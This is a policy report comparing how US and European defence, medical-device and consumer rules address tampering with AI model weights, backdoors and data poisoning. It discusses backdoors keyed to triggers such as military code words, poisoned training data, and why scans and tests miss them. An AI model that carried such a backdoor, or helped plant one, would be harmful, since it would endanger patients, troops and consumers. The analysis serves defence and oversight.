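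Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO report, describes two survey comments relevant to checking a model. A Marine Corps respondent said they could not get the Responsible AI tools in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A project using such a model can't establish the provenance that the AI guide recommends.

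### Speed, and the evidence for commercial models

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that military AI would be a race, and that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. His strategy that month set new timelines for AI development. Congress has also pushed for speed. Section 1521 of the 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials who handle cloud-hosted systems, and section 1513 requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slower AI development.

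Fast approval can also improve security. If every new version takes a year to approve, a unit may have to keep using a model with a known fault, or go without a model during a campaign. An organisation that can approve a replacement in days can recover much faster from tampering. Waiting does not improve security by itself, because a backdoor is just as hard to find after six months in a queue.

In September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies under the Pentagon's oversight had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance, Military Times reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI. On that view, testing speeds up adoption in the long run because troops will use a system whose limits they understand.

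The criticism is strongest for commercial models. A programme that commissions a vehicle classifier can require the developer by contract to keep the training data and let the government search it. With a general-purpose commercial model, the vendor has usually finished training before the Pentagon becomes a customer and may treat the data as a trade secret. The official may then have only the vendor's description to put under "training background". In a separate review of AI purchases across the federal government, GAO noted concerns that vendors may be training models on flawed data.

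Vendors could fairly reply that ordinary errors come to light sooner in their models, which millions of people use, than in a classifier that only one army has. This argument is much weaker for a backdoor whose trigger is a military code word or the name of a particular ship, which the public would have no reason to type.

The case for speed justifies shorter queues and more automated checks, but not accepting less evidence about where the weights came from. A vendor that prepared its provenance records before the sale would not slow the approval. The January 2026 strategy gave the department's buyers two other priorities, neither of which concerns tampering. It made "model objectivity" a primary criterion and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use. The condition on usage policies is at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude.

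### Pending bills

Several proposals would give officials more information about tampering, but none was law by late 2026. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. According to the news site The Vanguard USA, it would require large AI contractors to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent tampering with weights. They would also have to report known or suspected sabotage of their models and recertify the information at least every 90 days. If an incident posed an acute national security risk, contractors would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell Congress.

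The bill covers companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These thresholds would include the leading AI laboratories and the bigger firms that build on their models. A small company that trains its own target classifier would fall outside the bill, even though its model might be used more directly in a weapon.

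Senator Adam Schiff's bill S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add to it. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets would need anti-tamper mechanisms, quarterly cyber tests and records detailed enough for investigators to review an attack. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would keep a central repository of failures and unintended behaviour. If a backdoor caused one strange error in each of five units, someone searching that repository might connect the errors.

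The bill would also require a new review when a weapon's algorithms change materially from what officials approved. It doesn't specify whether new weights count as a change of algorithm. A contractor could argue that retraining changes only data, because it leaves the code unchanged. Most semi-autonomous weapons would still be exempt from the senior review, although the design and testing requirements would apply to them.

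The defence authorisation act for 2027 could add further provisions. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. A programme office can prepare for such provisions but can't cite them as requirements.

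### British and European approaches

The British counterpart to these rules is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence issued the mandatory first part in November 2024. Teams have to address safety, security, quality and ethics throughout a system's life, and each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. The publication lets teams choose their own methods, including how they look for a backdoor.

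The more useful difference is that British defence projects normally need a safety case, which is an assurance case whose top claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An American programme can write one too, but none of the four approvals above is built around it. With a safety case, a reviewer can check in one place what supports the claim that nobody has altered the weights, and whether the rest of the argument holds if that claim is false. But a team that never considered tampering could leave the claim out.

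European work on military aircraft starts from civil aviation, where certifiers traditionally trace each line of code to a written requirement. Learned weights can't be traced this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate. They then show that the data represent those conditions, control and record the training, and test the trained model on separate data. Finally, they check that the model still behaves correctly after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.

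European defence researchers are trying to adapt this method. Its records would help an investigator trace a poisoned data set, and the last step could expose a fault introduced during conversion. But learning assurance mainly aims to find and correct mistakes in training. A civil developer can collect pictures of runways in fog, rain and snow and argue that they cover what a pilot will meet, but a military developer has no way to photograph a deception that the enemy hasn't used yet. Even a data set that represents every known condition may contain a few examples that someone planted. A military version would therefore need separate evidence about who could change the data and the weights, and tests that assume someone has changed them.

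## Finding what medical-device rules require

A company that wants to sell clinical decision support software in the United States first has to establish whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If so, the FDA can ask before the product goes on sale how the company protects the model against tampering. Otherwise, the model can reach hospitals without that review.

### Which tools count as devices

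Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Decision support software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
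3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this test. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, includes these two examples:

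| Criterion | List of treatment options for kidney failure | Alarm for sepsis or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: uses the diagnosis, test results and demographics | Met in this example, but hourly pulse readings would count as a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Met: offers several options | Not met: gives a specific diagnosis or directive |
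| 4. Professional can review the basis | Met: cites the guidelines and shows how the patient matches them | Not met: the decision is too urgent |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

Software that analyzes X-rays or scans fails the first criterion, so the triage programs described earlier are devices. Software that advises patients directly fails the third, although the FDA has separate policies for some low-risk products.

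Whether the FDA oversees a tool can depend on how urgent the decision is. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside FDA oversight, but the FDA does oversee one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The FDA's reason is that clinicians are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, when they have no time to consider anything else.

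In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also relaxed its enforcement of the third criterion. A tool that gives a single recommendation still fails the criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The FDA could withdraw this concession by revising its guidance, but only Congress can change the four criteria.

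### What can influence care without review

Software outside the definition does not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices before or after it goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. The developer of the kidney-failure tool therefore doesn't have to tell the agency who can change the model's weights or how it protects updates.

Suppose someone tampered with that tool so that it left transplantation off the list for certain patients. Every remaining option would be a real treatment that matched the guidelines. A doctor who opened the guidelines could find the missing option, so the fourth criterion gives some protection. But the doctor would need a reason to look, and automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The explanation comes from the same software, which could also leave out the passage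 on transplants.

Developers of complex models may find the fourth criterion hard to meet. Innolitics' transcript describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool is a device because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, show that the training and validation data were independent, or identify what influenced each recommendation. If the developer supplied all this, the tool might fall outside FDA oversight. That information would help a doctor judge ordinary errors, but it would look the same if someone had altered the weights after validation.

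The exclusion also covers some of the checks meant to catch a bad recommendation. Software that warns about dangerous drug combinations is not a device if it meets all four criteria. Ordering software was the most likely safeguard when a poisoned language model recommended ibuprofen with warfarin. Drug-combination warnings often come from lists of rules that a pharmacist can inspect, but a hospital can't assume the FDA has reviewed them.

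One can reasonably argue for exempting such tools from device review. According to Covington, critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute and held back innovation. A program that reminds doctors about vaccinations would gain little from a long review. But the four criteria cover software's inputs, purpose and transparency, not how easily someone could tamper with it. A hospital that buys a tool outside the device definition therefore has to request evidence of tamper resistance itself, preferably before signing the contract.

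### What the maker of a connected device must show

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices". These contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly enough to include a device with only a USB port. The manufacturer has three main duties:

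- It must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.
- It must supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components.

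These duties have applied to new premarket submissions since 29 March 2023. They apply to a device authorised earlier when a modification requires a new submission, so an old scanner program may still be in use without this evidence. Section 524B also does not cover devices exempt from premarket submission.

The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance recommends ways to meet these duties, but manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. The new version replaced references to the agency's old quality rules with references to the new ones (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*).

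#### Threat model and security risk assessment

A threat model describes how someone could attack the device and what the manufacturer has done about it. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages. The threat model should also cover the supply chain, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. The FDA's guidance barely mentions AI, but a manufacturer that follows it thoroughly would include the company that labelled its scans and the public repository that supplied its starting model.

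Manufacturers should also analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once. The guidance gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. A tampered model sent to many hospitals should be part of the same analysis, even though its errors would be harder to notice than a restart.

The security risk assessment then rates each threat by how easily someone could exploit it. According to one passage, a software fault that appears occasionally in normal use may be acceptable as a safety risk, but an attacker might learn to cause it continuously. The false shortcuts that models learn on their own are faults of this kind, so the manufacturer should assess them as security risks too.

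#### Testing and the component list

The recommended tests include feeding the device malformed inputs, scanning it for known vulnerabilities, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The manufacturer should report how independent the testers were, how long they worked, and what they tried and found. It should repeat security tests after release, for example once a year.

Like the scans in defence programmes, these tests would not normally reveal a backdoor already in the weights. The manufacturer needs separate tests for hidden behaviour, and the guidance does not specify any.

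For each software component, the manufacturer should report known vulnerabilities, whether the supplier still maintains it, and when support will end. A hospital can then find out whether its scanner uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. But the list need not identify the public model from which the manufacturer fine-tuned its product, or the data sets it used. Espinosa, in *AAMI CR515:2025*, recommends an "AI bill of materials" that records both, along with a fingerprint of each model file, but notes that the FDA does not separately require one. Espinosa runs a company that sells security services to device makers, but an AI bill of materials would help anyone tracing a poisoned model.

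#### Integrity controls and changed models

The FDA recommends that devices accept only digitally signed updates, check software and settings before running them, and keep logs that investigators can use later. It warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that detect accidental errors. An attacker who changes a file can calculate a new code to match. The guidance also distinguishes integrity from validity, since a signature can show that data are unchanged but not that they are correct.

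The FDA's treatment of later changes is less convincing. It lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" among changes that are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Manufacturers can submit less security documentation for these changes. A retrained model could fit this description, although retraining may bring in new data from new suppliers and change nearly every weight.

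Espinosa argues that retraining should always prompt a review of the threat model, even when the manufacturer is following a change plan the FDA has already approved. That is the safer reading for learned models. The FDA reserves the right to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask about the new training data.

The FDA can reject a device over weak security. In one example, a manufacturer seeks 510(k) clearance for nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If further test data did not resolve the problem, the FDA would probably decide that the software was not substantially equivalent to the older product, which would block 510(k) clearance.

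### From a security cause to a patient's injury

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers harm from security failures as well as electrical faults or misleading screens. It distinguishes between a hazard (a source of possible harm), a hazardous situation (the circumstances that expose someone to the hazard), and harm (the resulting injury). If altered weights caused a sepsis alert to miss a warning, the hazardous situation would be a patient with untreated sepsis, and the harm could be organ failure or death.

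An annex to the standard divides the probability of harm into two parts:

*P* = *P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose one missed alert in ten causes lasting injury, so *P*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1. If a backdoor suppresses the alert by chance for one septic patient in a million, *P* is one in 10 million. If an attacker puts the trigger in a chosen patient's record and it suppresses the alert 95 per cent of the time, *P* is 0.095, or almost one in ten.

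Tampering mainly changes *P*<sub>1</sub>. When a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, as with a deliberate attack, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. Controls on *P*<sub>2</sub>, such as having a nurse check the patient every hour, make lasting injury less likely whether the model missed an alert because of tampering or an ordinary error.

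The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer risks from the security assessment to the safety assessment. Without this transfer, the security team might record "unauthorised change to model file" as a data problem while the safety team never considers that a patient could go untreated. The transfer should also work in the other direction, because a security control can create a safety risk. A device that will not run an altered model prevents tampered advice, but it may leave a ward without alerts overnight.

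### What the AI documents add on poisoning

The FDA's most relevant AI document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. The agency released it in January 2025, marked "Not for implementation". It covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage an AI device throughout its life. Finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

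The draft names data poisoning, which Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* summarises as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists recommended defences including validated data, fingerprints of the training data, access controls and continuous monitoring of the model's performance.

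The draft's status may matter less than it appears. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning. Some of the questions are about products with a single USB port, or products for which the agency had not previously requested security documents. This is the firm's experience rather than a count of submissions, but a manufacturer would be unwise to wait for the final text.

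CR515, a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), deals specifically with the security of machine-learning devices and describes 15 types of threat. According to Hogan Lovells, these include changing training data or model parameters to reduce performance or introduce backdoors, and compromising machine-learning libraries or other outside components. CR515 therefore covers changes to finished weights as well as poisoned data. ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* explains that the report supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard for managing security risks.

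According to Arnett's *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515 AI ML Enabled Device Cybersecurity*, the FDA added CR515 to its recognised standards in a list that took effect on 19 February 2026. Espinosa dates the entry in the agency's database to 22 December 2025. Recognition lets manufacturers cite CR515 in a submission, but it does not make CR515 compulsory or certify a product that follows it.

AAMI (2026) chose the shorter format of a consensus report because the threats were developing quickly. Eric Henry, a quality and compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed, considers the list valuable but says the shorter format leaves it unclear how CR515's advice fits into the usual process for developing medical software, so companies may apply it differently. He has also seen FDA staff copy text from supposedly optional standards into letters about deficient submissions.

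CR515 is useful mainly because it makes omissions easier to spot. Espinosa describes threat models for AI devices that cover passwords and network connections but not the model's weights, and so would apply equally well to a device without a model. A reviewer with a list of 15 threats can ask why poisoning is missing. Judging whether the manufacturer's answer is good enough is harder, because neither recognition nor a list of threats provides a reliable test for backdoors.

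Guidance on generative AI is even less settled. The August 2026 paper on generative AI devices is a discussion paper, so a manufacturer can use it to prepare questions but can't cite it as a requirement. Taylor reports that in October the FDA still listed drafting guidance on the subject as work for the coming year. A language model that qualifies as a device must still meet the existing device rules, including section 524B if it can connect to the internet.

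### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment in individual patients. It has no equivalent to the American exclusion for recommendations that a doctor can review. The kidney-failure tool would therefore probably be a device in Europe. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess it.

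The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. These duties are broad enough to cover altered weights but don't mention training data or backdoors.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. These include data poisoning, which targets the training data, and model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components used in training.

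The Act uses "model poisoning" in a narrow sense. A backdoored model that a manufacturer downloads and fine-tunes clearly fits. If someone edits the finished weights on an update server, the broader duty to resist interference applies instead. That duty applies less clearly to a manufacturer's own employee, who may not be a "third party", so the manufacturer should address insiders in its risk management file. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test.

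The original Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under either date, Article 15 does not yet apply to AI solely because it is in a medical device. Emergency patient triage is also on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the negotiators agreed to postpone the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Manufacturers of triage software should check the final text in the EU's Official Journal before relying on the extra time.

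Devices already on sale when the duties begin will generally be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the AI Act where Article 15 would not apply directly, and setting AI requirements through device law instead. Manufacturers could then avoid two overlapping sets of rules, but protection against poisoning would depend on what the Commission wrote into the new device rules.

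### Hospitals and the United Kingdom

American hospitals have fewer duties than manufacturers. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the result was a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer. A hospital may never report an error caused by a backdoor if it looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Henry told Arnett that the FDA does not usually inspect hospitals, so the questions a hospital asks before buying a device are important. He recommends that hospitals review the threat model and component list, and ask what the vendor assumed about data inputs, what the device logs, how the vendor tests updates, and what happens if the model's behaviour changes after an update.

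Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, EU hospitals will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for errors discovered late, such as a missed tumour, because the hospital may already have deleted the record of the model's output.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. England's National Health Service adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, and a suitably trained clinician must oversee them. The standards can apply even to health software that is not a medical device,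 so the kidney-failure tool could need a safety case in an English hospital although it would need no FDA review in an American one. Neither standard prescribes a test for altered weights, but hospital staff can use their own safety case to consider how tampering with the weights would affect patients.

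## Comparing these requirements with those for consumer applications

A company can usually release a consumer app without official approval. The company still has legal duties, but regulators and courts mostly step in after something has gone wrong. Three examples illustrate what this means for tampering: a chatbot, a phone app that sorts photographs, and a fitness band that estimates its wearer's blood pressure.

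### European security rules

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then have to meet them only if they are substantially modified afterwards. The act excludes medical devices and products developed or modified exclusively for defence. An off-the-shelf app still has to comply if an army buys it.

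Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a model depends partly on how people access it. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now* (2026), a fitness band and its companion app count as one product, but software that people only use through a browser is not a product. The act therefore doesn't cover a chatbot's website. If the same company offers a phone app that can't work without the model on its servers, the act covers that server software as part of the app. The act could therefore cover the same model for app users but not for browser users.

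Before release, the manufacturer must assess the security risks, including risks to users' health and safety. It must list the main software components, take care that components from other companies don't weaken the product, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must also protect its data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. That duty clearly applies if someone replaces the photo app's weights on a customer's phone. It applies less clearly to poisoned training data, because the customer receives the same product that the manufacturer released. The requirement on known vulnerabilities doesn't cover a backdoor that nobody has found.

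Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The act puts wearable health monitors and general-purpose smart-home assistants on a list of "important" products with a stricter procedure, so the fitness band would get more scrutiny than the photo app. The manufacturer may still be able to do the assessment itself if it follows an official European standard, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance.

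The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on sale. Manufacturers must report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents through a platform that opened the same day. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report later (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

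Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) gives a compromised channel for security updates as an example of a severe incident. A flaw that nobody appears to have exploited does not by itself trigger the duty to report. If a researcher found a backdoor in the photo app but no sign of its use, the manufacturer might not have to report it unless the evidence also showed that an intruder had been in the company's systems. Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

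#### General-purpose models

The chatbot's developer also has duties under the EU's AI Act, wherever the model runs. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The summary names the main sources, so it would not help anyone find 250 poisoned documents.

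The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Developers of such models must conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify a test for backdoors.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires them to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This resembles the defence practice of naming someone to accept a risk, except that everyone given these responsibilities can work for the company that sells the model.

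### Who pays when a consumer product fails

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and under its preamble developers of AI systems count as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). It also covers connected services. Baird (2025) quotes the example of a health-monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors, much like the fitness band.

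An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes injury, harm to property and the loss of personal data, so a customer could claim if a tampered photo app destroyed family pictures. Several provisions matter for tampering:

- The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because an attacker also contributed to the damage.
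- The manufacturer can't escape by contract, or by arguing that the fault arrived later in an update it controlled.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer is still not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Research on undetectable backdoors could give this defence some force. A claimant could reply that a proper check of the supplier or the training data would have exposed the backdoor, without anyone having to find it in the weights. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules.

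A claimant also has to suspect the product, and someone who receives one bad answer from a chatbot has little reason to think of tampering.

### American consumer law and the wellness policy

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include weak security and false claims about security. It usually acts after the practice has occurred. In 2013 it settled with TRENDnet, which had marketed home cameras as secure before hackers posted live pictures from nearly 700 of them. The FTC doesn't approve models before release, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind.

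Some states go further. California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features that protect the device and its information from unauthorised modification and other threats. The requirement would cover the fitness band's weights, but only public authorities can enforce it.

The band estimates blood pressure, but the FDA may still choose not to enforce medical-device rules for it. The agency's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy issued on 6 January, covers products that are for general wellness only and pose a low risk. The FDA does not intend to check whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether they follow the rules on premarket review, manufacturing quality and incident reporting. The policy also states that a product's inclusion does not show that it is safe or effective.

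The 2026 version allows some bands to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without piercing the skin. The manufacturer must not present the estimates as a diagnosis or a guide to treatment, and must validate any values that look like clinical ones. The band may display a suggestion to see a health professional, provided that the message doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

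The FDA decides whether a product is low risk by asking whether it is invasive or implanted, or uses technology such as lasers that could hurt someone without specific controls. These criteria don't cover how easily someone could alter the product. If someone changed the weights of the band's model so that it showed normal readings for people with high blood pressure, the earlier validation would no longer apply, and some wearers might put off seeing a doctor for years. Liability for malfunctions remains an issue whether or not a product needs FDA review, according to a law firm's briefing on the policy (Mondaq, 2026).

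### Defence, clinical and consumer requirements side by side

The defence and clinical columns describe US rules. The consumer column covers EU and US rules, and includes the Cyber Resilience Act as if it already applied in full.

| | Defence | Clinical | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before release | Government officials, in separate approvals | FDA for devices, then the hospital; the hospital alone for exempt tools | The manufacturer; an outside assessor for some EU products |
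| Evidence demanded | Security controls, hazard analysis, trials; model provenance recommended | For devices: performance, threat model, security tests, component list | EU: risk assessment, technical file, component list. US: usually nothing to submit |
| Does a named person accept the remaining risk? | Yes | Not usually; the manufacturer judges it and the FDA reviews devices | No; an EU manufacturer declares that the product complies |
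| Control of updates | Programme office; the authorising official can require a new authorisation | Manufacturer; some device changes need a new FDA submission | Manufacturer, often automatically; substantial changes need a new EU assessment |
| Incident reporting | Contractors report certain network intrusions within 72 hours; no general rule for tampered models | Device makers report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days | EU: early warning within 24 hours. US: varies by product and state |
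| Independence of testing | Separate government testers for major programmes | Manufacturer's or hired testers; the FDA reads the reports | Mostly the manufacturer's own |
| Secrecy of results | Often classified | FDA publishes summaries; security files stay confidential | Files stay private, but EU makers must disclose vulnerabilities they have fixed |
| Who pays for harm | Mostly the government, through benefits or voluntary payments; suits face high barriers | Manufacturer, hospital or insurer, after a claim | EU: manufacturer, without proof of carelessness. US: depends on state law and sometimes contract terms |

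The severity and reversibility of the harm explain most of the first three rows. A user can correct a wrong label on a photograph in seconds, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong convoy. It therefore makes sense to require a decision before the harm for military and clinical systems, and to rely on penalties afterwards for consumer applications. This reasoning depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, though, and people use chatbots for purposes that manufacturers don't advertise. A person with chest pain who asks a public chatbot for advice could die from the same wrong answer as a hospital patient.

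The number of users matters too. Suppose someone has altered a fact that affects one medical question in 100,000. A chatbot that receives 10 million medical questions a week would give 100 wrong answers each week, while a hospital tool that receives 2,000 a week would give about one a year.

Military and consumer requirements differ on secrecy because the attackers differ. An army expects a hostile state to study any published weakness, so it has reason to keep test results secret. Consumer manufacturers face many attackers who want money or data, and their customers need to know which update to install, so they have reason to disclose weaknesses. Both policies are reasonable, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding what the army's testers missed.

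How quickly faults are found affects updates and reporting. A manufacturer with millions of users can expect complaints about an obvious fault within hours and can send everyone a correction. A hospital may need months to notice a fault, and a backdoor in a target classifier may not be triggered until a battle. Consumer rules can therefore rely more on fixing products after release, but this works much better for ordinary errors than for a backdoor that affects only a few chosen people.

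Unlike the other causes of these differences, whether people chose a risk doesn't explain who pays when they are harmed. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them. Later psychologists attributed much of that difference to dread and unfamiliarity, but most people would still expect more protection for someone who had no choice. A chatbot user chose the product and can stop using it, whereas a patient rarely knows which software read the scan, and a civilian driving past a drone has no say in its use. Yet European consumers have the clearest right to compensation and civilians in a war have the weakest, because governments have kept much of their legal immunity from claims arising from combat.

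### Whether safety-critical use is held to a higher standard

Military and medical systems generally must meet a higher standard than consumer products for scrutiny before release, but this is less true of other protections. Several officials examine a major weapon system, and the FDA reviews most software that reads scans, while no outsider has to examine the photo app.

Exempt clinical tools are the clearest exception. In the United States, the kidney-failure tool described earlier needs no FDA review, although it advises doctors about serious illness. In the EU, by contrast, a fitness band will have to protect its data and programs against unauthorised changes under a law written for that purpose.

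Reporting deadlines can also be longer for the more dangerous product within a single legal system. An EU manufacturer has 24 hours to give warning of an exploited weakness in a fitness band, but generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident with a medical device. That limit falls to ten days after a death and two for a serious public health threat. The longer deadline is partly justified because investigating a patient's injury takes longer than confirming an intrusion, but not when the manufacturer already knows that someone has replaced the medical device's model.

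Consumer law is sometimes stricter about who may accept a risk. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers must judge the remaining risk against the law's requirements, not their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If they can't reduce the risk enough, they may have to redesign the product or change its purpose. In American defence, the responsible official decides what risk is acceptable, and the AI security controls are recommendations. The consumer rule is binding but may not be demanding in practice, because the fitness band's manufacturer may be the only party that checks its own reasoning. The defence official, however, works for the buyer and can refuse the system.

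All three fields also allow exceptions to the normal process. When the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, but not the legal review. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved device on evidence that it may be effective. The Cyber Resilience Act lets companies release unfinished software for a limited test period if they clearly label it as non-compliant. A waiver may save lives if troops or patients have nothing better, but attackers can also learn of a crisis from public reports, and a backdoor would be most useful to them then.

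Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that companies and some AI safety organisations have used fear of an arms race with China to replace established safety engineering with weaker methods that keep the same names, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". For comparison, they cite Starr's proposal to limit a person's annual risk of death from nuclear power to about 1 in 10,000. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI, so developers in effect choose their own.

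The paper's criticism of vague terms is fair, and the four military projects without identified risks in the GAO survey lend it some support. But the paper is mainly an argument about policy and doesn't measure how often armed forces field models below their own standards. A numerical limit would also do little against a backdoor, because the attacker controls how often it makes the model fail.

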